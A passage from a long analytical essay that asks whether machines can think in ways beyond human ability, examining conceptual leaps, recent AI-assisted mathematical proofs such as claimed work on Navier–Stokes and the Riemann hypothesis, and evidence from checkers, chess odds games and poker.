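Sotala adds that many of the limits on our brains have nothing to do with how useful more intelligence would be. The birth canal restricts the size of a baby's head, the brain needs a lot of energy, and nerve signals are slow. It would be a strange coincidence if more intelligence stopped being useful exactly where those limits stop us.

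Sotala concludes that machines could substantially outperform people in many fields by revising their plans as events unfold, as good players do in most games, rather than by making a master plan that covers every possibility. His argument doesn't depend on a higher kind of thinking. He deliberately sets aside models of the world that are better in kind than ours, to show that roughly human-like ones would be enough. His evidence comes from differences among people, however, so it is a better guide to abilities just above those of human experts than to anything far beyond them.

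### An undiscovered core of intelligence

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects much larger gains from a method that nobody has found yet. He thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that language models don't have it.

Byrnes's evidence is the cortex, the outer layer of the brain. He thinks its roughly 100 million similar units all run more or less the same learning method. That method must be fairly simple, since the instructions for building a brain fit into our genes and not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet people used the same brain that evolved on the African savannah to invent farming, computers and rockets. A person can learn to pilot a new kind of remote-controlled robot in a few hours, with no change to the brain's design. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about how the cortex does this, but no simulation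 based on them can do anything comparable.

Language models, by contrast, get nearly all their power from imitating human writing, which in Byrnes's view limits them to what people already know. Children can go beyond the language around them. Deaf children in Nicaragua created a grammatical language without having been exposed to one, which a language model trained without any grammatical text would not do. Byrnes expects that once someone finds the core, a single gaming graphics card could be enough to train a human-level system. He guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years of research.

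The obvious objection is that someone would already have found such a valuable method. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs like this are rare, but points out that people took a surprisingly long time to put wheels on suitcases. The cortex shows that some physical system can learn this way, but not that the method is simple enough for engineers to find soon or that it needs so little computing power. For those claims, he relies mostly on his own reading of neuroscience. The limit he sets on language models also looks less plausible than it did in 2025. If the review confirms the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, a model will have discovered something that no person knew. Byrnes could reply that this is still far from his own test, which is to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help.

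His forecast is radical, but it doesn't clearly describe a kind of thinking above the human kind. His working example is the human brain, and the improvements he lists include more neurons, higher speed, stronger curiosity and the ability to copy minds and merge what they have learned. He compares the result to a million sped-up, telepathic clones of the mathematician John von Neumann, which would mostly be speed and collective superintelligence. His core would be a kind of thinking above that of language models, but one that people already have.

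### What follows if there is no higher kind

Nobody has described an ability that a superior machine could have and people could never acquire, even with unlimited time and a patient teacher, but nobody has shown that such an ability is impossible. Deutsch's argument depends on an unproven step from being able to compute something to being able to understand it. The comparison with chimpanzees shows that some minds can never acquire certain abilities, but not that this is true of human minds.

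If Deutsch is right, premise 1 is false, because the tiers do not differ in kind. The top tier, defined as a higher kind of thinking, is then empty. Machines would never reach it, but only because there is nothing to reach, and the same would be true of people. The barrier described in premise 3 would therefore not exist.

Even if no kind of thinking lies above the human kind, machines might still make rapid conceptual leaps and outmatch people. A machine could make such leaps by thinking as people do, only faster. A community of minds like ours, running 1,000 times faster, could get through five centuries of argument about negative numbers in six months. A rival who can hold fifty considerations in mind will usually beat one who can hold four, whether or not the loser could have understood the winning plan afterwards.

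## Whether machines can make conceptual leaps

The first mark of transcendental intelligence is the ability to make rapid conceptual leaps. A result is a leap only if reaching it took a new concept or framework, so solving a very hard problem isn't enough. For example, in 2020 researchers split a 250-digit number into its two prime factors. The computation took the equivalent of about 2,700 years on a single processor core, but they used a method that mathematicians had known for decades.

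It also matters how much of the work the machine did. If a person picked the problem and saw which ideas might solve it, the leap may be the person's, even if a machine wrote every line of the proof.

### Leaps and hard searches

The philosopher Margaret Boden divided creativity into three kinds. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as a poetic image does. Exploratory creativity works within existing rules to find something new, such as a new recipe in an established cuisine. Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. A conceptual leap is transformational. Boden also distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas new to humanity. A schoolgirl who works out Pythagoras' theorem by herself has been creative only in the personal sense.

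General relativity is a clear case of a leap. In Newton's theory, gravity is a force that acts across a fixed space. In Einstein's theory of 1915, matter bends space and time, and planets follow the straightest available paths through them. Astronomers already knew that Mercury's orbit turns about 43 seconds of arc per century faster than Newton's theory predicts, and Einstein's equations gave that figure. Nobody could ask in Newton's terms how much the Sun bends the space around it. But a leap can include borrowed parts. Bernhard Riemann had described curved spaces in 1854, and Einstein's friend Marcel Grossmann pointed him to that mathematics.

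Move 37 is a harder case. In March 2016 AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol, and on its 19th turn in the second game it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where convention favoured the third or fourth. AlphaGo estimated that a human would choose the move about one time in 10,000. Lee said that he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine until he saw the move, which he called creative and beautiful, and AlphaGo won the game. But a Go board has only 361 points, and the move was legal from the start. It changed what players thought was good, but not the rules. Genewein and colleagues therefore class it as exploratory, along with AlphaFold's protein structures.

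These two cases suggest testing whether a long enough search using only the old concepts could have found the result. Such a search could have found move 37, but not general relativity, unless it covered every possible theory, in which case any discovery looks like the result of searching one enormous space. Formal mathematics really does have such a space, since a computer that lists all proofs in order of length will eventually reach every provable statement. New definitions don't change which of the old statements can be proved, because anyone can replace a defined word with its definition.

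Definitions do make statements and proofs shorter. "There are infinitely many primes" is a short sentence, but without the word "prime" every use of the idea has to be spelled out, which soon becomes unmanageable in advanced mathematics. So in practice a new concept can be judged by whether it makes a hopelessly long argument manageable and whether it helps with other problems. Its usefulness on other problems can take years to establish, which makes results that are a few weeks old hard to judge.

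### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues list an "abstraction barrier" among the possible bottlenecks between AGI and ASI, and credit the hypothesis to Alexander Lerchner. It goes roughly as follows.

1. Basic concepts such as force begin with someone's experience of the physical world, which people then turn into symbols.
2. Today's models learn mainly from symbols that people have already produced.
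3. They can absorb and recombine those concepts, but they have no way of forming new basic ones.
4. So whatever is superhuman about them comes from speed and memory.

If this is right, the rapid rise in benchmark scores shows that models are mastering what people already know, and it would be a mistake to assume that progress will continue at the same rate beyond that.

Genewein and colleagues illustrate the point by imagining a modern model trained on as much text as it gets now, but with only the science from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity or quantum mechanics without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. That seems right, but a person would be just as unlikely to do it. Physicists needed more than two centuries of new instruments and measurements to get from Newton to Einstein. A fairer test would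 be whether the model could take the next step, as Newton did.

Step 1 contains two claims. The weaker one is that new concepts about the physical world need contact with it. Engineers could supply that contact with cameras, robots and laboratories, so waiting for experiments would slow machines down but not stop them. The stronger claim is that only a being with experiences can connect symbols to reality at all. If machines have no experiences, this would be a ceiling for machines only, but nobody has shown what experience contributes that measurement could not. Genewein and colleagues treat the whole matter as open.

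### Whether models only interpolate

Many sceptics make the simpler complaint that language models only interpolate in human data, meaning that they estimate between known points. Someone who knows the temperature at noon and at two o'clock can make a good guess for one o'clock, but a much worse one for midnight. If models could only fill gaps in this way, they would never get beyond what people have written.

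"Between" has a clear meaning for one quantity, such as the time of day, but a much less clear one when every example has thousands of features. Suppose a model has seen 100 examples, each made up of d independent measurements. A new example counts as inside the data if each of its measurements falls between the lowest and highest values the model has seen for that measurement. For one measurement, the chance of this is 99/101, because the new value is equally likely to have any rank among the 101 values and only the top and bottom ranks are outside. For all d measurements, the chance is (99/101)^d.

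| Measurements per example | Chance that a new example is inside the data |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 100 | 14% |
| 1,000 | About 2 in a billion |

With 1,000 measurements, practically every new example falls outside the data on at least one of them. Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun used a stricter definition of "between" in 2021 and concluded that interpolation almost never happens in more than about 100 dimensions. Yet models often do well on new examples with this many measurements, even though by this standard they are almost always extrapolating.

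That refutes the literal version of the complaint. A sceptic can answer that real measurements aren't independent. A photograph of a face has millions of pixels, but faces vary in far fewer ways, and a model might be interpolating along those. The sceptic may be right, but has to say which ways count, and there is no agreed method for deciding. Without one, even general relativity could be described as an interpolation between Riemann's geometry and Mercury's orbit.

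*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the worry a mathematical form. It starts from a 2024 theorem by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala on why language models hallucinate, or produce plausible but false statements. Under the theorem's assumptions, no learning algorithm could make discoveries, because a statement the model hasn't seen has almost no chance of being true, given the training data. The 2026 paper instead assumes a small frontier of conjectures, which the data make more plausible than noise but don't settle, and a vast set of falsehoods beyond it. A model can then make discoveries, but only by guessing on the frontier, where it will also produce falsehoods. The paper derives a limit on the ratio of discoveries to falsehoods.

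On this account, much depends on how easily someone can check the guesses. If only one guess in a thousand is true, a model can still make discoveries with a reliable checker, but without one it mostly produces errors. Mathematics has such a checker in Lean. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains that a model may propose thousands of flawed arguments, but only arguments that pass the check count. However, the theory takes the set of possible statements as given, so it is about exploratory creativity rather than conceptual leaps, which add statements that nobody could have made before.

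### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero taught itself chess, so it can't have been interpolating human data. It is therefore a good system to search for concepts that no person supplied.

In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that went with choosing one plan over a weaker alternative. They treated each pattern as a possible concept and kept it only if it was teachable and new, meaning that games between people didn't already contain it. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions and checked whether its choices improved.

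Four leading grandmasters then solved a set of positions unaided, studied AlphaZero's answers, and solved new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set, by between 6 and 42 percentage points. With only 12 or 16 positions in each set, a 6-point gain is one more position solved, so practice or luck could account for some of the gain.

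The study is modest evidence against the abstraction barrier, because a machine formed useful ideas that human players lacked, without human text, in a world where it could act and see the results. It is much weaker evidence of conceptual leaps. AlphaZero's developers chose the game, the rules stayed fixed, and the new ideas were largely unusual ways of weighing things grandmasters already understood, such as material against space. People could also learn these ideas, contrary to what one would expect from McGinn's idea of a closed mind.

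### Open problems in mathematics

Companies usually announce only the problems that their systems solve. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has a set of 68 open problems that gives a fairer picture because it counts failures too. The problems are connected with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and all of them were posed by people. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or about 3%, on a fixed budget.

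In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. This was the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

A result in September concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow always stays smooth, or whether the equations can break down after a finite time. This question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations can break down. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has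 solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) describes the example, in which a smooth outside force sets a resting fluid in motion. A vortex spirals inward and stretches, and its core shrinks as it spins faster.

People chose the question here too. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, its researchers heard rumours on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved, and then set their system to work on all those still open. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, one of the researchers. The Pioneer reports that the effort grew from about 100 agents (copies of a model that act with little supervision) to as many as 10,000. The agents needed about 88 hours and 2.7 million messages to one another, and the Lean proof took another 17 hours.

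The proof probably does not contain a new concept. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had already found a breakdown in the Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's internal friction. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* calls those equations a stepping stone to the Navier–Stokes problem. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the mathematician Martin Hairer says that everyone expected this Millennium problem to be the next one solved. Mathematicians who spoke to NPR believed that the proof was correct but found its 166 pages very hard to learn from. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said it could help the field after serious rewriting, but "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much". The proof may still contain a useful new idea that mathematicians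 have not yet found.

On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed a stronger result, in which the fluid reaches infinite speed with nothing pushing it. Two days later, Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside their team had checked it. A numerical certificate that the proof depends on was still missing.

In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts together, again from an unreleased model. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results among them. OpenAI said that those without a formal proof could contain errors. In *After the heroes*, Neal McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all the Lean proofs and checking that they were internally consistent, "not that I understood any of them". His check is useful, but it doesn't show that each formal statement matches the problem in its manuscript, and it can't identify new concepts. Specialists will need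 a long time to read all the manuscripts, and any conceptual leaps in them may go unnoticed until someone needs them.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The strongest candidate for a leap so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge worked on with Anthropic's Claude. He announced it on the same day as the second Navier–Stokes result.

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers grow. 25% of the first 100 whole numbers are prime, but only about 7.8% of the first million are. A nineteenth-century formula estimates how many primes there are up to any given number. The hypothesis, which Riemann posed in 1859, implies that the estimate is never off by much more than the square root of that number. Up to a million, the estimate is off by about 130, and the hypothesis implies an error of less than 550. In its usual form, the hypothesis is that a function called the zeta function equals zero only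 at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at points on one vertical line.

Alpöge explains the main idea in a note quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). His argument derives from one by Sergei Stepanov, who worked on a version of the problem in which polynomials replace whole numbers. A small case illustrates Stepanov's trick. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, counting repeated ones, so if you can build one with a tenfold root at every point you want to count, there can be at most ten such points.

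Whole numbers have nothing that obviously corresponds to a repeated root. Alpöge had seen two ideas work together in a simpler setting, and he steered the work towards a similar setting for whole numbers. This led the pair to imitate repeated roots with a chain of theta lifts, which are known operations for turning one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested that the chain should have about √X links for a sum over the numbers up to X, so a thousand links for a million. Alpöge thought this line alone would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

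The proof is better verified than any of the other recent claims. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, and a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several separate programs had accepted the proof. Two independent tools had also confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Experts had vetted that statement beforehand. To award its prize, the Clay Institute requires an eligible publication, at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute hasn't decided whether a proof that relied so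 heavily on Claude can win.

Early explanations of the proof suggest that it makes a new connection rather than creating a new type of mathematics. Understanding AI recalls that in March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said people prize problems like this one because solving them should take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas. In Boden's terms, the first would be transformational and the second combinational. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has set out the argument in 15 steps, and Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes how they link prime numbers to elliptic curves and theta functions, all of which mathematicians already knew well. One central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but can't be large. A simple illustration of how these requirements conflict is that the only whole number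 from 0 to a million divisible by 2^20 is 0, because 2^20 is 1,048,576.

It is too early to be sure, though. The Lean and Mathlib communities refer to "the new ideas in this proof". A chain of √X theta lifts may turn out to be an ingenious use of an old tool. If it instead becomes a standard way of giving whole numbers something like repeated roots, it would be a new concept by the test of usefulness elsewhere. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced an extension of the method to some related functions. This result stays close to the original problem, and Root.cz notes that it depends on three outside assumptions that still need checking.

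The proof's huge length is little evidence for or against a conceptual leap. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a version of only 76,000 lines. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that independent checks of it found no errors, but that Rubinstein's 265-page exposition still had gaps. On 2 December, Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a six-page note on the core of the argument, which MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) presents as the first accessible account.

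The credit is hard to divide. Riemann posed the question, and Alpöge chose the approach. One of the ideas he started from came out of OpenAI's work in October, according to the timeline Mowshowitz summarises. In a news report reprinted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, the mathematician Steven Strogatz compares Alpöge and Claude to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and that his own summary of its parts of the argument might make no sense. If he didn't yet understand those parts, he is unlikely to have thought of them himself.

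The work took only about six weeks, though the question had been open for 167 years and Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. On the day of the announcement, an independent mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, also released a draft proof of more than 900 pages. He had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI, and it takes a completely different approach. It is unfinished, but his former supervisor, Brian Conrad of Stanford, finds it credible. If it holds up, one person's methods were enough to solve the problem, and the machine mostly added speed.

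In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) suggests that the proof may be mathematics' move 37, a sign that AI has overtaken people in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking. The comparison may also be apt because move 37 astonished Go experts but was within the rules of the game.

### Research without a reliable checker

Outside mathematics, it is harder to check a result and to tell who had the idea. In September 2026 Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had already studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, people chose the question and had much of the answer. Even if Claude deserves most of the credit, a new enzyme system fits within the existing concept of an enzyme.

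*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) made a cleaner comparison by using the research questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers, so the agents could not have read the answers. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering. The researchers who wrote the original papers judged the two results and rejected both. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did about as well on one of the two questions.

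Two cases are a small sample, and researchers may be hard to please when someone else answers their own question, though they also know that question best. The outcome is what one would expect if models can produce many candidate ideas but depend on something outside them to reject the bad ones. Lean rejects a false proof in seconds or hours. Nothing comparable can reject a badly chosen experiment or an uninteresting conclusion, so a model has to judge for itself what is worth pursuing. People usually make that judgement when they choose the question, so the successes in mathematics provide little evidence of how well a machine would make it.

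### Training a model only on the past

In 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more direct test of whether machines can make leaps, which is to see whether an AI system with the information Einstein had in the early 1900s would come up with general relativity. He thought the systems of the time clearly would not. To run the test, researchers would pick a discovery, train a new model only on text from before it, and give the model the puzzles that scientists faced. The leap would be new only to the model, but because people already know what a right answer looks like, they could judge the model's idea without waiting decades.

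Several groups have built models of this kind. In late 2025 a team at the University of Zurich described Ranke-4B, a family of small models with cut-off dates from 1913 to 1946. The models are mainly meant to help historians find out how people thought at the time. In 2026 Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, a larger model trained on English text from before 1931. Neither project has shown that such a model can work out relativity or quantum theory for itself.

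A failure would be hard to interpret. Libraries hold far less text from before 1900 than the internet holds now, and a model trained on so little is weak at everything, so it might fail for lack of ordinary competence. The cut-off date also matters. A model with a cut-off of 1900 would have to reproduce leaps made by several people, because it would need special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, and Hermann Minkowski's joining of space and time in 1908 before it could start on gravity. A cut-off of 1914 would test only for the last leap, to a new theory of gravity.

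A success could be misleading because later text can leak into the training data. A scan of an 1880 book may include a preface from 1950, and a catalogue may give the wrong date. Engineers also often use examples written by modern models to teach a model trained on old text to answer questions, and those examples carry modern ideas. Talkie's makers found that a version of their model had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933. The question itself can also supply most of the leap, as when someone asks whether gravity might be a property of space. A careful test would give the model only the observations and see what questions it generates.

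Open problems avoid part of this difficulty, since there is no later text with the answer. When Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis, nobody had published a proof. But private text can also leak. Buckmaster and Alpöge had used OpenAI's programming tool Codex while drafting their work on fluids. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before it was public. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that the company has denied all the allegations about the proof's origins. But according to The Pioneer, OpenAI can't rule out that data from the pair's use of its products, with identifying details removed, helped improve its models.

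## Out-thinking an opponent in games

The second mark of transcendental intelligence, out-thinking capable opponents, is easier to measure than conceptual leaps, at least in games. Both players follow the same rules, and the result shows who did better. For some games, mathematicians can also prove how well anyone could play.

### Games with a proven best result

In any two-player game that has no luck or hidden information and must eventually end, either one player can force a win or both can force at least a draw. The proof labels every position as a win, loss or draw, working backwards from the finished positions. An earlier position is a win for the player to move if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, a loss if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent, and a draw otherwise. Repeating this eventually labels the starting position.

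Solving a game means finding whether the starting position is a win, loss or draw with perfect play, along with a strategy that guarantees that result. In Connect Four, the first player can force a win. In 2007, after 18 years of work, Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta announced that checkers is a draw. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, but the team didn't need to examine them all, because proving that a player can always draw requires considering every move the opponent might make but only one good reply to each. The team searched forward from the start until it reached positions with ten or fewer pieces, and it had already worked out the results of all 39 trillion of those.

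No intelligence can beat a checkers player who follows the drawing strategy. A superintelligence would draw every game against that player, as would anyone else who never made a losing mistake. The best human player, Marion Tinsley, was already close to this limit. He lost only seven games in a 45-year career and drew 33 of the 39 games in his 1992 match against Schaeffer's program.

### How draws hide differences in skill

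The Elo rating system converts results into a difference between players. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the higher-rated player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. That doesn't have to mean winning 76% or 91% of the games. A player who wins 52 games out of 100 and draws the other 48 also scores 0.76.

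The formula can also be rearranged to give the rating lead D from the expected score E: D = 400 × log10(E / (1 − E)). Suppose a player draws 90% of games against a perfect opponent and loses the rest. The player averages 0.45 points per game and the opponent 0.55, so the opponent's lead is 400 × log10(0.55/0.45), or about 35 rating points.

| Games drawn against a perfect player (the rest lost) | Score | Perfect player's lead |
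|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 191 points |
| 80% | 0.40 | 70 points |
| 90% | 0.45 | 35 points |
| 99% | 0.495 | 3 points |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0 points |

A perfect player with a rating lead of only 35 points would win practically every long match. With that lead, a player who never loses wins about 10% of games and draws the rest. If each game is independent, the chance that the weaker player gets through 100 games without a loss is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000.

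Ratings bunch together like this in games with a wide drawing margin, which is how far behind a player can fall without losing. Chess has a fairly wide margin, and good players exploit it. Defector's *Javokhir Sindarov Is Putting The Pressure On Gukesh Dommaraju* (2026) describes how Vladimir Kramnik took the world title from Garry Kasparov in 2000 partly by steering four games into the Berlin Defence, an opening that trades queens early, and drawing all four.

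Games between programs show the same effect. In *Diary STC rating list*, Schröder reports 27,000 games that a January 2026 version of the chess program Stockfish played against other strong programs. It won 8,937, drew 16,705 and lost 1,358, for a score of 64%, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 rating points. It won more than six games for every one it lost, so leaving out the draws would put its lead at about 327 points.

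### How far machines are above people

In May, CCRL (2026), a group that tests chess programs, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3,792 on its list for fast games. Lichess, a free chess site, gives the official fast-game rating of Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, as 2,838. The two ratings come from separate pools of players, since the programs on CCRL's list play only each other. If the ratings were on a single scale, Nakamura could expect about one draw in every 120 games against Stockfish. Stockfish 18 has a rating of 4,103 on CCRL's list for Chess960, in which the pieces start in shuffled positions, but that rating isn't comparable with a human's either.

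Results against people are better evidence. According to *Як комп"ютери остаточно перемогли людей* in the Ukrainian magazine Focus, Ruslan Ponomariov was the last person to beat a leading program on level terms, when he defeated Fritz in 2005.

Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov left it unclear whether the machine reasoned better or only did much more reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic researcher tunes chess software to turn a 200 MHz Pentium Pro* describes how Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic has since run modern software on a 1995 computer. Crafty, a program from 1996, played at a rating of about 2,400 on the old machine with ten seconds a move, and at 2,600 on a modern processor. Stockfish, adapted to the old machine and given the same ten seconds, reached 3,100, about 300 points above Kasparov at his best. The better software on slow hardware was thus 500 points stronger than the old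 software on fast hardware. Speed still plays some part, because even the old computer examines far more positions than a person can, and Stockfish normally uses a neural network that its developers trained in advance on much faster machines.

Stockfish isn't perfect, either. In an April 2025 game against Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on the ideas behind AlphaZero, Stockfish rated its own position as close to a certain win. Leela then gave up its queen to build a fortress, an arrangement of pieces that the stronger side can't break into, and the game was drawn after 132 moves. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) notes that people can readily see what Stockfish missed. A comment on *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* mentions composed puzzles whose solutions run to a couple of hundred moves. People can solve them because every move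 is forced, while programs get lost searching the side branches.

Most experts believe chess is a draw with correct play, but nobody has proved it, and nobody knows how often a perfect player would beat Stockfish. The many draws between top programs are only weak evidence that the programs play almost perfectly, since both may overlook the same wins.

Draws rarely obscure differences in skill in Go, because White usually receives compensation for moving second that includes half a point, which prevents ties. In 2017 DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, had won 100 games to 0 against the version that defeated Lee Sedol. That earlier version was already superhuman by most people's standards, but it was far from the strongest possible player. Go players measure large gaps in skill in handicap stones, which the weaker player puts on the board before the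 game starts. In January 2018 a program called Fine Art beat Ke Jie, then the world's leading player, after giving him two stones. No one knows how many stones a perfect player could give Fine Art. A full-size board has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions, and researchers have solved the game only on very small boards.

### How much material thinking can replace

In chess, a stronger player can give a weaker one a handicap, called odds, by starting without a piece. A player with an extra knight should win with correct play, so a machine that gives knight odds can win only if its opponent makes mistakes. Odds games therefore measure how much missing material better thinking can make up for against a particular opponent.

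An ordinary chess program isn't good at winning games that it starts with less material, because it assumes its opponent will always find the best reply, so every continuation looks lost. Leela's developers have made special versions that look for positions in which people go wrong. Sadler, a grandmaster who has studied these games, says that finding the best moves matters much less than creating and maintaining tension, even if that means giving up more pawns. The special versions also avoid even trades. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on them, points out that it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4.

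Leela's results depend heavily on how long the human has to think. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports a match against Aleksandr Lenderman, and the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass 2025) covers games against Fabiano Caruana and Joel Benjamin. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) gives Nakamura's results. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports two larger sets of games at rook odds, and its *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) gives Jeffery Xiong's score. A time limit of "3 min + 2 s" means three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds for each move.

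| Leela starts without | Human's time | Opponent | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | 3 min + 2 s | Caruana, then world no. 2 | 8.5 to 0.5 |
| A knight | Blitz (a few minutes) | Nakamura | 14 to 2 |
| A knight | 15 min + 10 s | Lenderman, grandmaster | 15 to 3 |
| A knight | 60 min + 30 s | Benjamin, grandmaster | 3.5 to 4.5 |
| A rook | 3 min + 2 s | Nakamura | 9.5 to 4.5 |
| A rook | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 44.5 to 14.5 |
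| A rook | 90 min + 30 s | 17 players, average rating 2,166 | 22 to 9 |
| Its queen (the human has no queenside knight) | 3 min + 1 s | Xiong, grandmaster | 14 to 20 |

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that Benjamin had an hour for each game, while Leela moved almost instantly. He won the match narrowly, although Caruana, a much stronger player, lost heavily at blitz. Based on the rook-odds games, the article estimates that Leela plays about 600 rating points worse in 90-minute games than in three-minute games. In slow games, it expects Leela to be evenly matched with a player rated about 2,400 at rook odds, and with one rated about 2,600 at knight odds. If those estimates are right, the world's best players would beat Leela in a slow game at knight odds.

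Beating Leela is still hard with the longer time limit. In Jerusalem, nobody won with an accuracy below 97%, measured by how closely their moves matched a strong program's choices, and some players lost with over 90%. Leela typically complicated the game until its opponent made a serious mistake that made the game close, then won through the opponent's smaller mistakes.

At the other extreme, a player with one minute for the whole game can be a queen ahead and still lose. Kaufman counted 338 wins, 50 draws and 58 losses for Leela when it started without its queen against very highly rated online players. The best of these players could outscore Leela if they had one more second per move, or two minutes instead of one, so a little more time to think can be worth a great deal of material.

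An opponent with modest skill can avoid losing if that is their only goal. Pablo Restrepo, an amateur, drew five of his 14 games against Leela at rook odds and lost the other nine. In several of the draws, he blocked the position with pawns and then moved his king back and forth between two squares while Leela failed to find a way through.

### Games with hidden information

*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains Leela's odd style by comparing it with rock-paper-scissors. Picking each option at random a third of the time breaks even on average against anybody, including a superintelligence that knows the strategy, but it can't do better than that. Against an opponent who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. But an opponent who notices can switch to scissors, so exploiting an opponent involves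 risk and is a different skill from avoiding losses.

Poker also has balanced strategies, and they include bluffing. Suppose there are 100 chips in the pot and a player bets 100 more, either with an unbeatable hand or as a bluff. The opponent can pay 100 to see the cards, and wins the 200 already on the table if the bet was a bluff. If one bet in three is a bluff, paying gains 200 a third of the time and loses 100 two-thirds of the time, which averages zero, so the opponent gains nothing by knowing how often the player bluffs.

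A balanced strategy makes money in poker, unlike in rock-paper-scissors, because opponents make mistakes that lose them chips even when nobody tries to exploit them. In January 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four leading professionals and finished about $1.8 million ahead in chips. Libratus computed an approximately balanced strategy by playing against itself, not by studying its opponents' habits, and refined it during each hand. Each night, while the professionals compared notes on its weaknesses, Libratus worked out better replies to the bet sizes that had exposed gaps in its play.

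With more than two players, a balanced strategy no longer guarantees that a player breaks even, because two opponents' choices can combine to hurt a third. Pluribus, a later program by Brown and Sandholm, still beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019. It also didn't adapt to its opponents. Neither program was designed to win as much as possible from a weak player, and a human expert who notices that someone folds too often might win more from that person than either program would.

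The best possible play is almost exactly known for one simpler form of poker, two-player limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of each bet. In 2015 Michael Bowling's group at the University of Alberta computed a strategy so close to perfect that even an ideal opponent couldn't be confident of having an edge after a lifetime of play.

### Weak players who beat superhuman Go programs

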